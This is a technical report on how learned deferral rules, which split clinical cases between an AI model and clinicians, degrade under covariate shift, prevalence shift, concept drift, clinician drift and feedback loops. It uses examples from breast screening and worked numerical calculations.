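# Concept drift and non-stationarity in learned deferral rules for clinical decision support

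## What a learned deferral rule is and what changes around it

A learned deferral rule is a function, fitted to data, that determines for each case whether a clinical AI model's output stands or the case goes to a clinician. Models and clinicians tend to make errors on different patients, so dividing the cases well between them can produce better results than either alone. Developers fit the rule to records of past patients and of what clinicians concluded about them, then apply it to new patients. If the patients, the equipment, the disease or the clinicians have changed since those records were made, the division may no longer be a good one. Statisticians call a process whose behaviour changes over time non-stationary, and machine-learning researchers call one important form of such change concept drift.

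In breast screening, for example, women without symptoms have a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, every year or every few years. More than 99% of the exams are free of cancer, according to *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, so radiologists spend most of their reading time on normal images. In the German national programme, two radiologists read each exam independently and a consensus conference settles their disagreements. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated a model doing part of one radiologist's reading.

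The model in that study is a neural network that scores each exam from 0 to 1 for suspicion of cancer. The deferral rule consists of two deferral thresholds, the scores at which cases pass from model to clinician. An exam that scores below the lower threshold counts as normal, one that scores above the upper threshold counts as suspicious, and everything in between goes to the radiologist. The rule's coverage is the share of cases the model handles without a clinician, which here are the exams that score outside the middle range.

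Leibig and colleagues chose the thresholds using validation data, which are records set aside for such choices. In their main setting, 97% of the validation cancers score above the lower threshold and 98% of the normal exams score below the upper one. The table gives results from two screening sites whose exams were not used to build the model. Sensitivity is the share of cancers flagged, and specificity is the share of healthy exams cleared.

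| Arrangement | Exams cleared as normal by the model | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | none | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| Model alone | 91.3% | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Rule with thresholds at 95% and 99% | 73.8% | 86.8% | 95.9% |
| Rule with thresholds at 97% and 98% | 63.0% | 89.8% | 94.3% |
| Rule with thresholds at 99% and 95% | 44.5% | 93.3% | 91.0% |

The model alone does worse than the radiologist on both counts, but the 97% and 98% setting does better on both because the model decides only the exams on which its score is extreme. These gains are simulated, and the calculation assumes that the radiologist accepts every confident output. It also counts only cancers that screening found, so a tumour that surfaced between two rounds is not counted as a miss for either the model or the radiologist. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review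 of work published from 2015 to 2025, finds good support for AI as a second reader and none yet for AI as an autonomous replacement for the radiologist. A deferral rule falls between those two uses, since the model acts alone on some exams and not at all on others.

The thresholds also depended on the radiologists. For each pair of candidate thresholds, the researchers computed the sensitivity and specificity of the model and radiologist together, and picked a pair that raised sensitivity without lowering specificity. The two thresholds therefore reflect how one model scored a particular set of women and how well particular radiologists read their mammograms between 2007 and 2020.

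### The team's error and the best possible rule

Let x stand for what the model receives (here the mammogram), y for the truth, h(x) for the model's answer and m for the clinician's. The deferral rule r(x) equals 0 when the model keeps the case and 1 when the case goes to the clinician. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, write the error of the team as

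L(h, r) = E[ 1{h(x) ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 0} + 1{m ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 1} ]

E is the average over patients, and 1{…} equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 when it is false. The first product counts the model's mistakes on cases it keeps, and the second counts the clinician's mistakes on deferred cases. Neither product counts mistakes the clinician would have made on kept cases or the model would have made on deferred ones.

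Only one of the two products applies to any given patient, so the error is smallest when the rule makes the better choice for each patient separately. The best model answers with the most probable diagnosis, and the best rule defers when

P(m = y | x) ≥ max over k of P(y = k | x)

The left side is the clinician's chance of being right on a case that looks like this one. The right side is the chance that the most probable diagnosis is the true one, which is the best any model could do from x. For an imperfect model, the right side is instead that model's own chance of being right. The clinician may also know things not in x, such as the patient's history, and so can be more accurate than even a model that makes perfect use of the image.

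A deferral rule should compare how likely the model and the clinician are to be right on a given case, rather than rely on the model's confidence alone. Suppose the model has a 70% chance of being right about a mammogram. The exam should go to a radiologist who is right on such exams 80% of the time, but stay with the model if the radiologist is right only 60% of the time. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a model that may be poor at recognising melanomas that lack pigment. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, deferring those cases makes the team perform worse.

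Older work on classifiers that may abstain assigned a constant penalty c to abstaining, so the classifier answers only when its confidence is at least 1 − c, regardless of who decides the remaining cases. Madras and colleagues proved that their formulation reduces to the older one exactly when the decision-maker's loss is the same on every case, which is not true of radiologists.

Counting all mistakes equally works poorly for screening. When fewer than 1% of exams show cancer, a team that called every exam normal would be right more than 99% of the time. Mozannar and Sontag's general version therefore allows any penalty for each kind of mistake and for using the clinician's time. The best rule then compares expected penalties instead of the chances of being right used in the simple version.

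### Training the model and the rule together

Nobody knows the two probabilities in that comparison, so developers have to estimate them or learn the decision directly. Learning to defer refers to training methods that fit the deferral rule to the errors of both the model and the human, often while training the model itself. Madras and colleagues proposed the first such method. For each training case, the loss is the model's loss if the model decides and the human's loss if the system defers. A hard yes or no would block gradient-based training, so the system outputs a probability of deferral and training minimises the expected loss under that probability. Once trained, the system defers when the probability exceeds one half. Madras and colleagues also describe a simpler variant that places two thresholds on the score of an existing classifier, as the German rule does. They lacked good data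 on real decisions, so they tested the method on simulated decision-makers, some of them biased or inconsistent.

Mozannar and Sontag supplied the version on which most later work builds. The team error L is hard to minimise directly, because it jumps between 0 and 1 and has no useful slope. The usual remedy is a surrogate loss, a smooth stand-in that training can minimise. Their network has one output g(k) for each diagnosis k and one extra output, g(⊥), for deferral. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the outputs into positive shares that add up to 1:

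p(k) = exp(g(k)) / Σ exp(g(j)), where the sum runs over all diagnoses and ⊥

The loss on one training case is then

loss = − log p(y) − 1{m = y} · log p(⊥)

The first term is the ordinary loss for training a classifier. It is large when the share on the true diagnosis is small, so minimizing it raises that share. The second term raises the share on deferral, but only when the clinician got the case right. The two terms then conflict, because the shares must add up to 1. When the clinician got the case wrong, the second term is zero and the network learns only the diagnosis. After training, the system defers when the deferral output is at least as large as every diagnosis output.

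Mozannar and Sontag proved that minimizing this loss leads to the right choice between diagnosing and deferring. At the minimum, the share on each diagnosis k equals P(y = k | x) / (1 + P(m = y | x)) and the share on deferral equals P(m = y | x) / (1 + P(m = y | x)). Because the denominators are the same, comparing shares amounts to comparing the clinician's chance of being right with the model's. Suppose an exam has a 70% chance of being normal and a 30% chance of showing cancer, and the radiologist is right on such exams 80% of the time. The shares are 0.39 for normal, 0.17 for cancer and 0.44 for deferral, so the exam goes to the radiologist. The radiologist's accuracy is thus built into the outputs, although no one enters it as a number.

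The proof assumes unlimited data and functions that can take any shape. The guarantee is weaker for a restricted family of models. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) recounts how later researchers found that minimising this surrogate can miss a model and rule in the family that together make no errors, which led to a series of alternative losses. Mozannar and Sontag themselves added a weight α to the first term on cases the clinician gets right. A small α encourages the network to use its capacity on other cases.

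Training the classifier and the deferral rule together can help when the models have limited flexibility. With unlimited flexibility, one could instead fit a classifier, fit a second model of when the clinician is right, and compare their confidence. Mozannar and Sontag show how this separate approach can otherwise fail, using a made-up population of two groups. The expert is perfect on the larger group, and a straight line can separate the diagnoses only in the smaller one. A linear classifier trained alone fits neither group well because it is fitted to both, whereas joint training lets it leave the larger group to the expert and fit the smaller one well.

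If clinicians become unavailable, a model specialised in this way is of little use on the cases it would have deferred to them, as *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) points out. Joint training also needs a human judgement on every training case, which a screening programme with double reading has in its archive. Once a deferral rule is running, however, new human judgements arrive only for deferred cases, and programmes often check true outcomes unevenly between deferred and undeferred cases. Because of this one-sided feedback, the data a deployed system produces differ in kind from the data used to train it.

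### Fitting a rule on top of a locked model

Hospitals that buy a diagnostic model usually cannot retrain it, because the vendor holds the code and the data and the regulator has approved a fixed version. CoDoC (Complementarity-driven Deferral-to-Clinical Workflow), a system from Google and DeepMind, leaves the model unchanged and learns only the deferral rule. For each past case, it needs the model's score between 0 and 1, the clinician's interpretation, and the true diagnosis from a biopsy or other follow-up (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023, *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*). It needs no images, and a few hundred cases are typically enough.

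*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes the computation. The model predicts disease when its score is above an operating point θ and no disease when it is below. The developers choose a weight λ between 0 and 1 that sets how much sensitivity counts relative to specificity. From the past cases they estimate four curves, each showing the distribution of the model's scores for one combination of truth (disease or none) and clinician's opinion (disease or none). Together with θ, these curves show the scores at which the model tends to be right and the clinician wrong, and the reverse.

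From these curves comes what the developers call the advantage function, the net gain from deferring at a score z. Below θ the model would clear the patient, so deferring changes the result only when the clinician finds disease. That is a gain if the disease is there and a loss if it is not. With λ as the weight on sensitivity, the advantage is

λ · p(z, clinician finds disease | disease) − (1 − λ) · p(z, clinician finds disease | no disease)

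Above θ the model would flag the patient, and deferring matters only when the clinician finds nothing:

(1 − λ) · p(z, clinician finds nothing | no disease) − λ · p(z, clinician finds nothing | disease)

The rule defers wherever the advantage is positive. Its deferral thresholds are the scores where the advantage crosses zero, and they typically enclose a middle band much like the German one.

The raw data do not determine exactly where these crossings fall, because with few cancers on record the observed scores have gaps between them. A threshold's position within a gap doesn't affect the result on past cases, but it will matter for future ones. Dvijotham and colleagues therefore smooth the four curves by kernel density estimation, which replaces each observed score with a small bump and adds the bumps up. They use a separate validation set to choose the width of the bumps. The smoothed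 advantage has definite crossings. Smoothing performed almost the same as a direct search for thresholds on the large British dataset, but it gave better results on unseen exams in an American dataset with only 26 cancers for tuning.

In the British screening data, CoDoC with deferral to the usual two readers and arbitration reached a sensitivity of 68.3% and a specificity of 96.9%, compared with 67.6% and 96.1% for the readers without CoDoC. It also reduced the number of human readings per exam from 2.1 to 0.7. (Sensitivity is lower than in the German figures because the British study also counts cancers found up to 39 months after the exam.) All of these results come from historical records. A rule that uses only the model's score can benefit only from differences between model and clinician that are reflected in that score. CoDoC improved on three of five commercial systems for tuberculosis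 on chest X-rays. For the other two, the researchers found almost no improvement, even when they allowed up to ten deferral bands and fitted them directly to the test data, which favours the rule.

When the rule is kept separate from the model, a hospital can adjust the scores or thresholds (recalibration), re-estimate the rule while the model stays fixed (refitting), or have the model itself trained again (retraining). If the model is locked, the hospital can do only the first two itself.

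### What can change

Both ways of learning assume a world that holds still. Madras and colleagues describe the human as a fixed, unknown function, and Mozannar and Sontag take their cases as independent draws from a single distribution. That distribution covers three things, the inputs x, the outcomes y and the clinician's answers m, and it splits into three factors:

P(x, y, m) = P(x) · P(y | x) · P(m | x, y)

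The three factors describe which patients and images arrive, what the images mean, and how the clinician responds to them. Each factor can change while the others stay the same.

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs, P(x), while the relationship between input and outcome stays the same. If a screening centre installs mammography machines from another manufacturer, its images will look different even though the women's breasts have not changed. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, treat changes of scanner and of patient demographics as the standard cases in imaging. For models that use patient records, the cause may be administrative. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* gives the example of a revised screening procedure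 after which doctors order fewer of the laboratory tests a model relies on.

Concept drift is a change over time in P(y | x), the link between input and label. The same monitoring paper cites the example of hospital census models, which predict how full a hospital will be. During the COVID-19 pandemic, people with mild illness stayed away and complications rose, so admitted patients tended to be sicker than before. The mix of patients also changed, so this example is not purely concept drift. In breast screening, concept drift would occur if pathologists revised which early lesions count as cancer, because the same image would then have a different label.

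Prevalence shift affects both of the first two factors. The disease becomes more or less common while its appearance, P(x | y), stays the same. For example, pneumonia is more frequent among patients who have a chest X-ray in winter than in summer, but it looks the same on the film. This shift changes the probability of disease given an image, P(y | x). If a mammogram carried a 10% risk of cancer and cancers then became twice as common, the same mammogram would carry a risk of about 18%. A model that still put out 10% would no longer be calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities would not match observed frequencies. Roschewitz and colleagues define prevalence shift with P(y | x) held fixed, but the usual definition, which the arithmetic above depends on, holds P(x | y) fixed. They are right, though, that the cause of a shift matters, because adjusting a model's outputs for a new prevalence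 is easy and often works, but can badly damage calibration when the real cause is a new scanner.

The third factor is the clinician. Clinician drift is a change over time in the accuracy of the clinicians who receive deferred cases. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a workshop study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. Such drift can reverse after a break and can happen while patients, images and disease all stay the same. In response, the paper proposes a rule that depends on time as well as on the image. A drop in accuracy on deferred cases does not by itself prove that the radiologists have changed, because a rule that starts to send them harder exams will produce the same drop. Unlike an ordinary prediction model, which is exposed only to changes in patients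 and disease, a deferral rule is also exposed to changes in its clinicians.

Researchers use these terms loosely. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) follows a common convention in which any change in the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes is concept drift, a change in P(y | x) is real drift, and a change in P(x) alone is virtual drift. In this report, "concept drift" means only a change in P(y | x).

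### Tempo, and the difference between time and place

Changes also differ in how they arrive. A sudden change replaces the old conditions all at once, as when American hospitals moved from the ninth to the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases, going from about 13,000 diagnosis codes to about 68,000. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2025) analysed records of more than 40,000 patients at a Boston hospital from 2008 to 2019. The years fell into two clusters, before and after the switch, even though the researchers had grouped the codes into broad chapters to soften its effect. Models that predicted death in hospital performed worse across the switch, though these models had no deferral rule attached. The break between the clusters is clear, but its exact position is uncertain because the anonymised dates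 may be off by up to a year.

*Learning under Concept Drift* (2010) distinguishes two patterns of gradual change. In one, old and new conditions coexist while the new ones slowly take over, as when a screening programme replaces its machines one at a time. The first exams from the new machines are then easy to mistake for random noise. In the other, which the paper calls incremental, conditions change through many small intermediate steps, as when a detector slowly ages. In recurring change, old conditions return, as with the winter rise in pneumonia or radiologists' fatigue at the end of each morning. If conditions are going to return, a deferral rule should retain what it learned from them, but refitting it only to the latest data discards that information.

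Much of the evidence about change comes from moving a system to another hospital rather than following it through time. The definition of dataset shift in *Causality matters in medical imaging* covers both, because it uses a marker for whether a case belongs to the training data or the test data, and the marker may stand for a later year or a different town. In practice, two hospitals can differ in patients, machines, readers and reading customs all at once, and *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* notes that disease prevalence alone can vary drastically between sites. Changes within one hospital, by contrast, may come slowly and one at a time, sometimes with warning, and they affect clinicians who already work with the system and may be adjusting to it.

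A test at a new site therefore shows whether a rule tolerates a difference of a certain size, but not how soon a difference of that size will develop at the original site or whether anyone would notice in time. In the German study, the rule still performed well at two outside sites with different women and different radiologists, which is evidence of robustness. But although the exams span fourteen years, the researchers split the data from the six development sites by patient and not by date, so exams from the same years could fall on both sides of the split. The good result at those sites does not show how a rule fitted in 2010 would have performed in 2020.

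## Theory: how an unchanged rule goes wrong when conditions change

The damage from an outdated deferral rule depends on how many patients it sends to the worse decision-maker and on how much worse that decision-maker is. Leitão and colleagues raised the problem early, in 2022, when they noted that learning to defer did not account for concept drift, a system's effect on its environment, or changes in how people make decisions. They also noted that it had no way to update a rule from data collected after deployment.

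### The cost of misrouting

Let a(x) be the clinician's chance of being right on a case minus the model's chance:

a(x) = P(m = y | x) − P(h(x) = y | x)

The best rule defers when a(x) is positive and keeps the case when it is negative. Take a case on which some other rule r makes the opposite choice to the best rule r*. If r keeps a case that should go to the clinician, the team's chance of being right is lower by a(x). If r defers a case that should stay with the model, the chance is lower by −a(x). The loss is the size of a(x) either way, and there is no loss where the two rules agree. Averaging over patients gives the cost of misrouting:

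L(h, r) − L(h, r*) = E[ |a(x)| · 1{r(x) ≠ r*(x)} ]

For an outdated rule, r is the rule that was best under the old conditions, while a(x), r* and the average are all defined under the new ones. In *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) proved a version in which each deferral carries a penalty c, so a(x) − c replaces a(x). They studied cascades, in which a small model passes some inputs to a larger one, but the mathematics is the same when a clinician replaces the larger model.

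Suppose 70% of patients are in group A and 30% are in group B. The model is right on 90% of A and 75% of B, and the clinician is right on 85% of both. The best rule lets the model decide cases in A and defers those in B to the clinician, which gives correct decisions in 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 85% = 88.5% of cases. Now the model's accuracy on A falls to 80%. The unchanged rule gives correct decisions in only 81.5% of cases, while deferring every case to the clinician would give 85%.

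The team's accuracy has fallen by 7 percentage points, and half of that loss comes from misrouting (0.7 × 5 = 3.5 points). No rule can recover the other half, because the better decision-maker on group A is now right 85% of the time instead of 90%. To recover the misrouting loss, the clinician would have to read all cases instead of 30% of them. This adds 70 readings per 100 patients and prevents 3.5 mistakes, or 20 readings for each mistake prevented. A hospital that considers 20 extra readings worse than one mistake is better off keeping the current rule. If clinicians can read only half of all cases, they can take group B and 20 of the 70 patients in group A, which brings the team's accuracy to 82.5%.

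The table repeats the calculation for other changes. In each row, the old rule still keeps A and defers B, and any quantity not mentioned stays at its original value.

| Change | Team under the old rule | Team under the best rule | Lost to misrouting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.5% | 88.5% | 0 |
| Model falls to 80% on A | 81.5% | 85.0% (defer everyone) | 3.5 points |
| Model falls to 86% on A | 85.7% | 85.7% | 0 |
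| Model rises to 90% on B | 88.5% | 90.0% (keep everyone) | 1.5 points |
| Group B grows to 60% of patients | 87.0% | 87.0% | 0 |
| Clinician falls to 70% on both groups | 84.0% | 85.5% (keep everyone) | 1.5 points |
| Model and clinician both fall 5 points on both groups | 83.5% | 83.5% | 0 |

A fall in the team's accuracy therefore does not reliably show whether the rule is out of date. When the model drops to 86% on group A, the team loses 2.8 points, but the old rule is still the best one. The team's accuracy does not change when a vendor improves the model on group B, even though a new rule would add 1.5 points and send no cases to the clinician.

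### A different mix of patients

Covariate shift leaves a(x) unchanged as long as clinicians respond to each kind of patient as before, because a(x) describes what happens after a patient of that kind arrives. A rule that makes the right choice for every possible patient therefore stays right. When group B grows to 60% of patients, accuracy falls and the clinician's workload doubles, but the rule should still route each patient the same way.

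Developers fit deferral rules to limited data, so the rules are rarely right for every patient. A mistaken choice for a rare kind of patient adds little to the average loss, but covariate shift can make such patients common, and the same mistake then adds more.

When workload is limited, the best rule also depends on the mix of patients. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) describes one way to meet a coverage target, by setting the deferral threshold at the matching percentile of scores in a validation set. If the mix of patients changes, the same threshold gives a different coverage. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that capping the share of deferred cases is equivalent to applying a penalty c to each deferral. The penalty that holds deferrals at 30% will be higher when more patients are of the kind that benefits from a clinician. If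 group B makes up 60% of patients and the hospital can defer only 30%, it has to choose among patients whom the old rule would all have deferred.

A rule that sees only the model's score can also go wrong when the mix of patients changes. Patients with the same score can differ in a(x), so the rule can at best act on their average, which depends on the mix. Suppose that among mammograms scored at 0.3, the radiologist is 10 points more accurate than the model on dense breasts and 10 points less accurate on fatty ones. If 40% of these exams show dense breasts, the average advantage of deferring is −2 points, and the rule leaves them all to the model. The programme then invites younger women, whose breasts tend to be denser, and the share rises to 60%. The average is now +2 points, so the exams should go to the radiologist, even though a(x) has not changed for any individual woman. A rule that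 also used breast density would not have needed to change.

Jitkrittum and colleagues worked out when a deferral rule can rely on confidence alone. A rule based on the model's true chance of being right matches the best rule at every level of deferral if that chance ranks cases in the same order as the model's advantage over the second decision-maker. A clinician who is equally accurate on all cases satisfies this condition, but a specialist who excels on one group and does badly on another may not. Where the condition holds, patients with the same chance also have the same a(x), so a change in the patient mix cannot change the average a(x) among them. The result assumes that the confidence is the true probability, which a neural network's score only approximates.

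### A new prevalence

Under prevalence shift, Bayes' theorem gives each patient's new risk. The calculation is simplest in odds, where the odds of an event are its probability divided by one minus its probability:

new odds for a patient = old odds × (odds of disease at the new prevalence ÷ odds at the old prevalence)

Suppose prevalence rises from 5% to 10%. The odds of disease in the population rise from 0.053 to 0.111, a factor of 2.11. For a patient whom a calibrated model scored at 2%, the odds rise from 0.0204 to 0.0431, a risk of about 4.1%. The model still outputs 2%, so a rule that clears everyone scored at 2% or less still clears this patient, at about twice the risk the hospital meant to accept. To clear only patients whose true risk is 2% or less, the hospital would have to lower the threshold to about 0.96% on the model's old scale.

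The same factor applies to a whole group of cleared patients. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) describes rule-out thresholds chosen on stored images to reach a negative predictive value of 98%, meaning that 98% of the cleared nodules should be benign. The study then recalculates this value for other prevalences, assuming that the rule still clears the same share of malignant nodules and the same share of benign ones. A negative predictive value of 98% at 5% prevalence then falls to 95.9% at 10%. According to the study, this calculation isolates the effect of prevalence. In practice, the nodules may also become easier or harder to classify, or the equipment may differ.

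In medical imaging, thresholds often become wrong when prevalence changes. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023), which covers 30 image classification tasks, shows that decision rules carried over from development data can give suboptimal decisions at a new prevalence. The classifiers in that study did not defer cases to a clinician.

A change in prevalence can affect a deferral rule less than it affects a rule-out threshold. Google's CoDoC relies on separate score distributions for diseased and healthy patients, and a change in prevalence alone alters neither. If clinicians read as before, CoDoC's thresholds remain the best ones for the chosen weight λ on sensitivity, but λ itself may need to change. When disease is twice as common, a one-percentage-point gain in sensitivity prevents twice as many missed diagnoses per thousand patients, so a hospital that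 set λ by weighing missed cancers against false alarms has reason to set it again.

All such adjustments require an estimate of the new prevalence, but a hospital may not have confirmed diagnoses for recent patients. *Inference with generalizable classifier predictions* (2021) describes a way to estimate prevalence from the scores alone. For each candidate prevalence, the analyst corrects every score using Bayes' theorem and averages the corrected scores. The best estimate is the candidate closest to the resulting average. The method assumes that the model was calibrated on its training data and that only the prevalence has changed. If a new scanner raised every score, the estimated prevalence would rise even if the true prevalence had not.

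### A change in the disease or in the clinician

Concept drift can change a(x) for the same image. If pathologists begin to count a certain early lesion as cancer, a model trained on the old labels will still call it benign with the same confidence. The rule does not defer these exams, because the model's score does not reflect the change. Jitkrittum and colleagues list this kind of change among the conditions under which confidence-based deferral fails, since confidence that was sound on the training data may no longer be.

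Whether the rule should defer those exams depends on which definition the radiologists apply. Those who have learned the new definition will be right where the model is wrong, so a(x) rises and the exams should go to them. If the radiologists still apply the old definition, they make the same mistakes as the model, and deferring to them gains nothing. The remedy then is to teach the radiologists or retrain the model.

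Clinician drift can make a rule wrong although the model is unchanged. The time-dependent rule of Mou and colleagues adds a time t to the clinician's side of the comparison and defers when

P_t(m_t = y | x) ≥ max over k of P(y = k | x)

The right side has no t because the task is stable. For a given patient, the best choice changes only if the clinician's accuracy crosses the model's, which Mou and colleagues call a temporal crossing. In the worked example, a clinician whose accuracy falls from 85% to 80% on both groups is still more accurate than the model on group B, so the old rule remains the best. At 70%, the clinician is less accurate than the model on both groups, but the old rule still sends group B to the clinician.

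The clinician may also change. *Learning to Defer to a Population* (2024) treats a complete change of expert as the extreme case of a change in expert behaviour, and notes that some cases then go to a human when the model would do better, while others stay with the model when the human would do better. A hospital makes such a change if it fits a rule to three senior radiologists and then staffs the reading room with trainees, even if its software stays the same.

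If the model and the clinician decline equally, cases may not need rerouting. Suppose an ageing detector blurs every image and lowers the accuracy of both by 5 points on every kind of case. Then a(x) is unchanged and the old rule is still the best one, but the team is 5 points less accurate and the hospital should repair the detector. Equal declines on average do not guarantee that the old rule remains best. If the blur lowers the model's accuracy by 10 points on group A and not at all on group B, and lowers the clinician's by 7 points on both, each has lost 7 points overall. The model and the clinician are then 80% and 78% accurate on group A, and 75% and 78% accurate on group B. The old rule still happens to be right, but the clinician's margin on B has shrunk from 10 points to 3.

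### What the rule's own records leave out

A hospital needs a(x) to tell whether a rule is out of date, but a deployed rule keeps it from observing part of a(x). In the worked example, a hospital that checks outcomes will find that the model's accuracy on group A has dropped to 80%. It also needs to know how accurate clinicians would be on group A, but no clinician has read those cases since the rule went live.

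Palomba and colleagues describe the gap in the language of clinical trials. Each case has two potential outcomes, one if the model decides and one if the clinician decides, and the effect of deferring is the difference between them. If developers can run the model on every case, they know both outcomes for each deferred case and can calculate the effect of deferring it. A hospital that has handed some of its doctors' work to a model wants to know instead how the handover affected the cases the model now decides, but the doctors' answers for those cases do not exist.

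Regression discontinuity can still recover some information at the deferral threshold by comparing cases just on either side of it. If each decision-maker's average accuracy changes smoothly with the score, a jump in accuracy at the threshold measures the average of a(x) there. When deferring carries no penalty, the best rule should show no jump. If clinicians are clearly more accurate just inside the deferred range than the model is just outside it, the threshold should move so that more cases are deferred. Because the estimate applies only near the threshold, it can support a small adjustment but cannot detect a large group of cases elsewhere on which the model is confident and newly wrong. The method also needs true outcomes on both sides of the threshold. Palomba and colleagues tested it on one synthetic and four real datasets.

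Deferring too little is harder to detect than deferring too much. The records contain both the model's output and the clinician's answer for every deferred case, so a hospital can compare them to find unnecessary deferrals, but they contain no clinician's answer for the cases the rule wrongly keeps. Mou and colleagues point out that a system that has learned to avoid a tired expert may rarely defer, and so cannot detect when the expert has recovered. A hospital can reduce the problem with audits that send some kept cases to a clinician anyway.

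Refitting the rule to its own records can make matters worse. Mozannar and Sontag suggested filling in the missing human judgements with a model of how clinicians behave. Leitão and colleagues object that undeferred cases differ systematically from deferred ones, so the model would be trained on a different kind of case from those it fills in. Suppose clinicians are right on 85% of group B, which is deferred, and would be right on 95% of group A, which is not. An analyst with only the deferred cases may assume 85% everywhere and conclude that a model with 90% accuracy should keep group A. The team would lose 3.5 points of accuracy, and new records collected under the same rule would never contradict the assumption.

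True outcomes can also be missing, a problem Leitão and colleagues call selective labels. In their example of fraud detection, a purchase can prove fraudulent only if it goes through. In cancer screening, the missing outcomes are those of cleared exams, since a woman whose exam the model clears has no biopsy. If she has a tumour, it is found only when it causes symptoms or shows on a later exam.

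Even the feedback that does arrive comes late. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), a theoretical study of language models that pass queries to busy experts, models this delay. Deferred queries wait in a queue, and each label becomes available only after an expert has handled the query. A clinic with a backlog faces the same delay, so it learns about its clinicians most slowly when their reading load is heaviest.

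### When decisions change the data

A deployed system can itself cause change. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) distinguishes several kinds of feedback loop, two of which are directly relevant to deferral. In a model feedback loop, earlier predictions influence which data the next model learns from, as happens when only deferred cases include a clinician's judgement. In an outcome feedback loop, a decision changes what happens to the patient, and the changed outcome enters later training data. Most work on outcome loops concerns models that predict a patient's risk and advise clinicians but have no deferral rule.

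Successful treatment can make a good model look bad. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019), in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*, argued that the better a model and the treatment it prompts work, the faster the model will appear to degrade. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, illustrate this with a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Clinicians respond to a high predicted risk by giving fluids and hydrocortisone, which keep the patient's blood pressure up. The records then show a high predicted risk but no dangerous drop in blood pressure.

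Retraining on such records can undo the benefit. Suppose a group of patients has a 40% risk of deterioration without treatment and a 20% risk with it, and the system defers patients to a clinician for treatment when their predicted risk is above 30%. The first model, trained on untreated patients, predicts 40%, so the system defers the group and 20% of them deteriorate. A model retrained on those outcomes predicts 20%, so the system stops deferring them. Their risk returns to 40%, the next model predicts 40%, and the system defers them again. This cycle continues with each retraining because acting on either prediction makes it wrong.

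Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, supply a general theory of predictions that influence what they predict. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that arises when a model with parameters θ is in use. Retraining means finding the best parameters for the data that the current model has produced:

θ_next = the θ′ that minimises the average loss of model θ′ on data from D(θ)

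A model is performatively stable if retraining returns the same model. In an example adapted from "Performative Prediction", a patient characteristic x is either +1 or −1, the model predicts a probability of 1/2 + θx, and the true probability is 1/2 + μx + εθx, where ε measures how strongly the prediction influences the outcome. Retraining then gives θ_next = μ + εθ. If μ and ε are both 0.2, a model that starts at θ = 0.2 moves to 0.24, then to 0.248, and approaches 0.25.

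The model with the lowest prediction error has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), or about 0.33, and differs from the stable model because a more extreme prediction pushes the two groups' outcomes further apart, which makes them easier to predict. In medicine, accuracy could improve in this way through additional deaths among patients who were predicted to die.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a minimum amount of curvature everywhere) and a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. If any of these three conditions fails, retraining may never converge. The example with the 30% threshold breaks the last condition, since a slight change in predicted risk switches treatment on or off for the whole group. A later review with the same main title, *Performative Prediction* (2023), describes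 extensions of the result, including one in which inaccurate predictions make users lose trust in the model.

These theorems give limited reassurance about deferral rules, because the team error is not smooth and the usual surrogate loss is not convex in the parameters of a neural network. The theory also assumes that the same model produces the same data whenever it is used, which is not true in a hospital where the scanners and clinicians are changing as well.

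Some feedback loops make a harmful model look accurate. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital that withholds extracorporeal membrane oxygenation, in which a machine does the work of the lungs, from patients whose predicted survival is below 10%. The model predicts 9% survival for patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, so they do not receive the treatment and die. After retraining, the model predicts 0%. If the technology has since improved, the hospital will not find out, because it no longer tries the treatment on these patients.

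van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, worked out when this can happen. Their measure of accuracy is the AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome above one who does not. In their motivating example, a hospital reserves palliative radiotherapy for patients likely to survive six months, and predicts survival from how fast the tumour grows. Fast-growing tumours, however, respond better to radiation. Suppose there are equal numbers of both kinds, that 60% of patients with slow tumours survive with or without treatment, and that 40% of those with fast tumours survive with it and 25% without it. When the hospital stops treating fast tumours, 15 more patients in every 100 with such tumours die, and the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.68.

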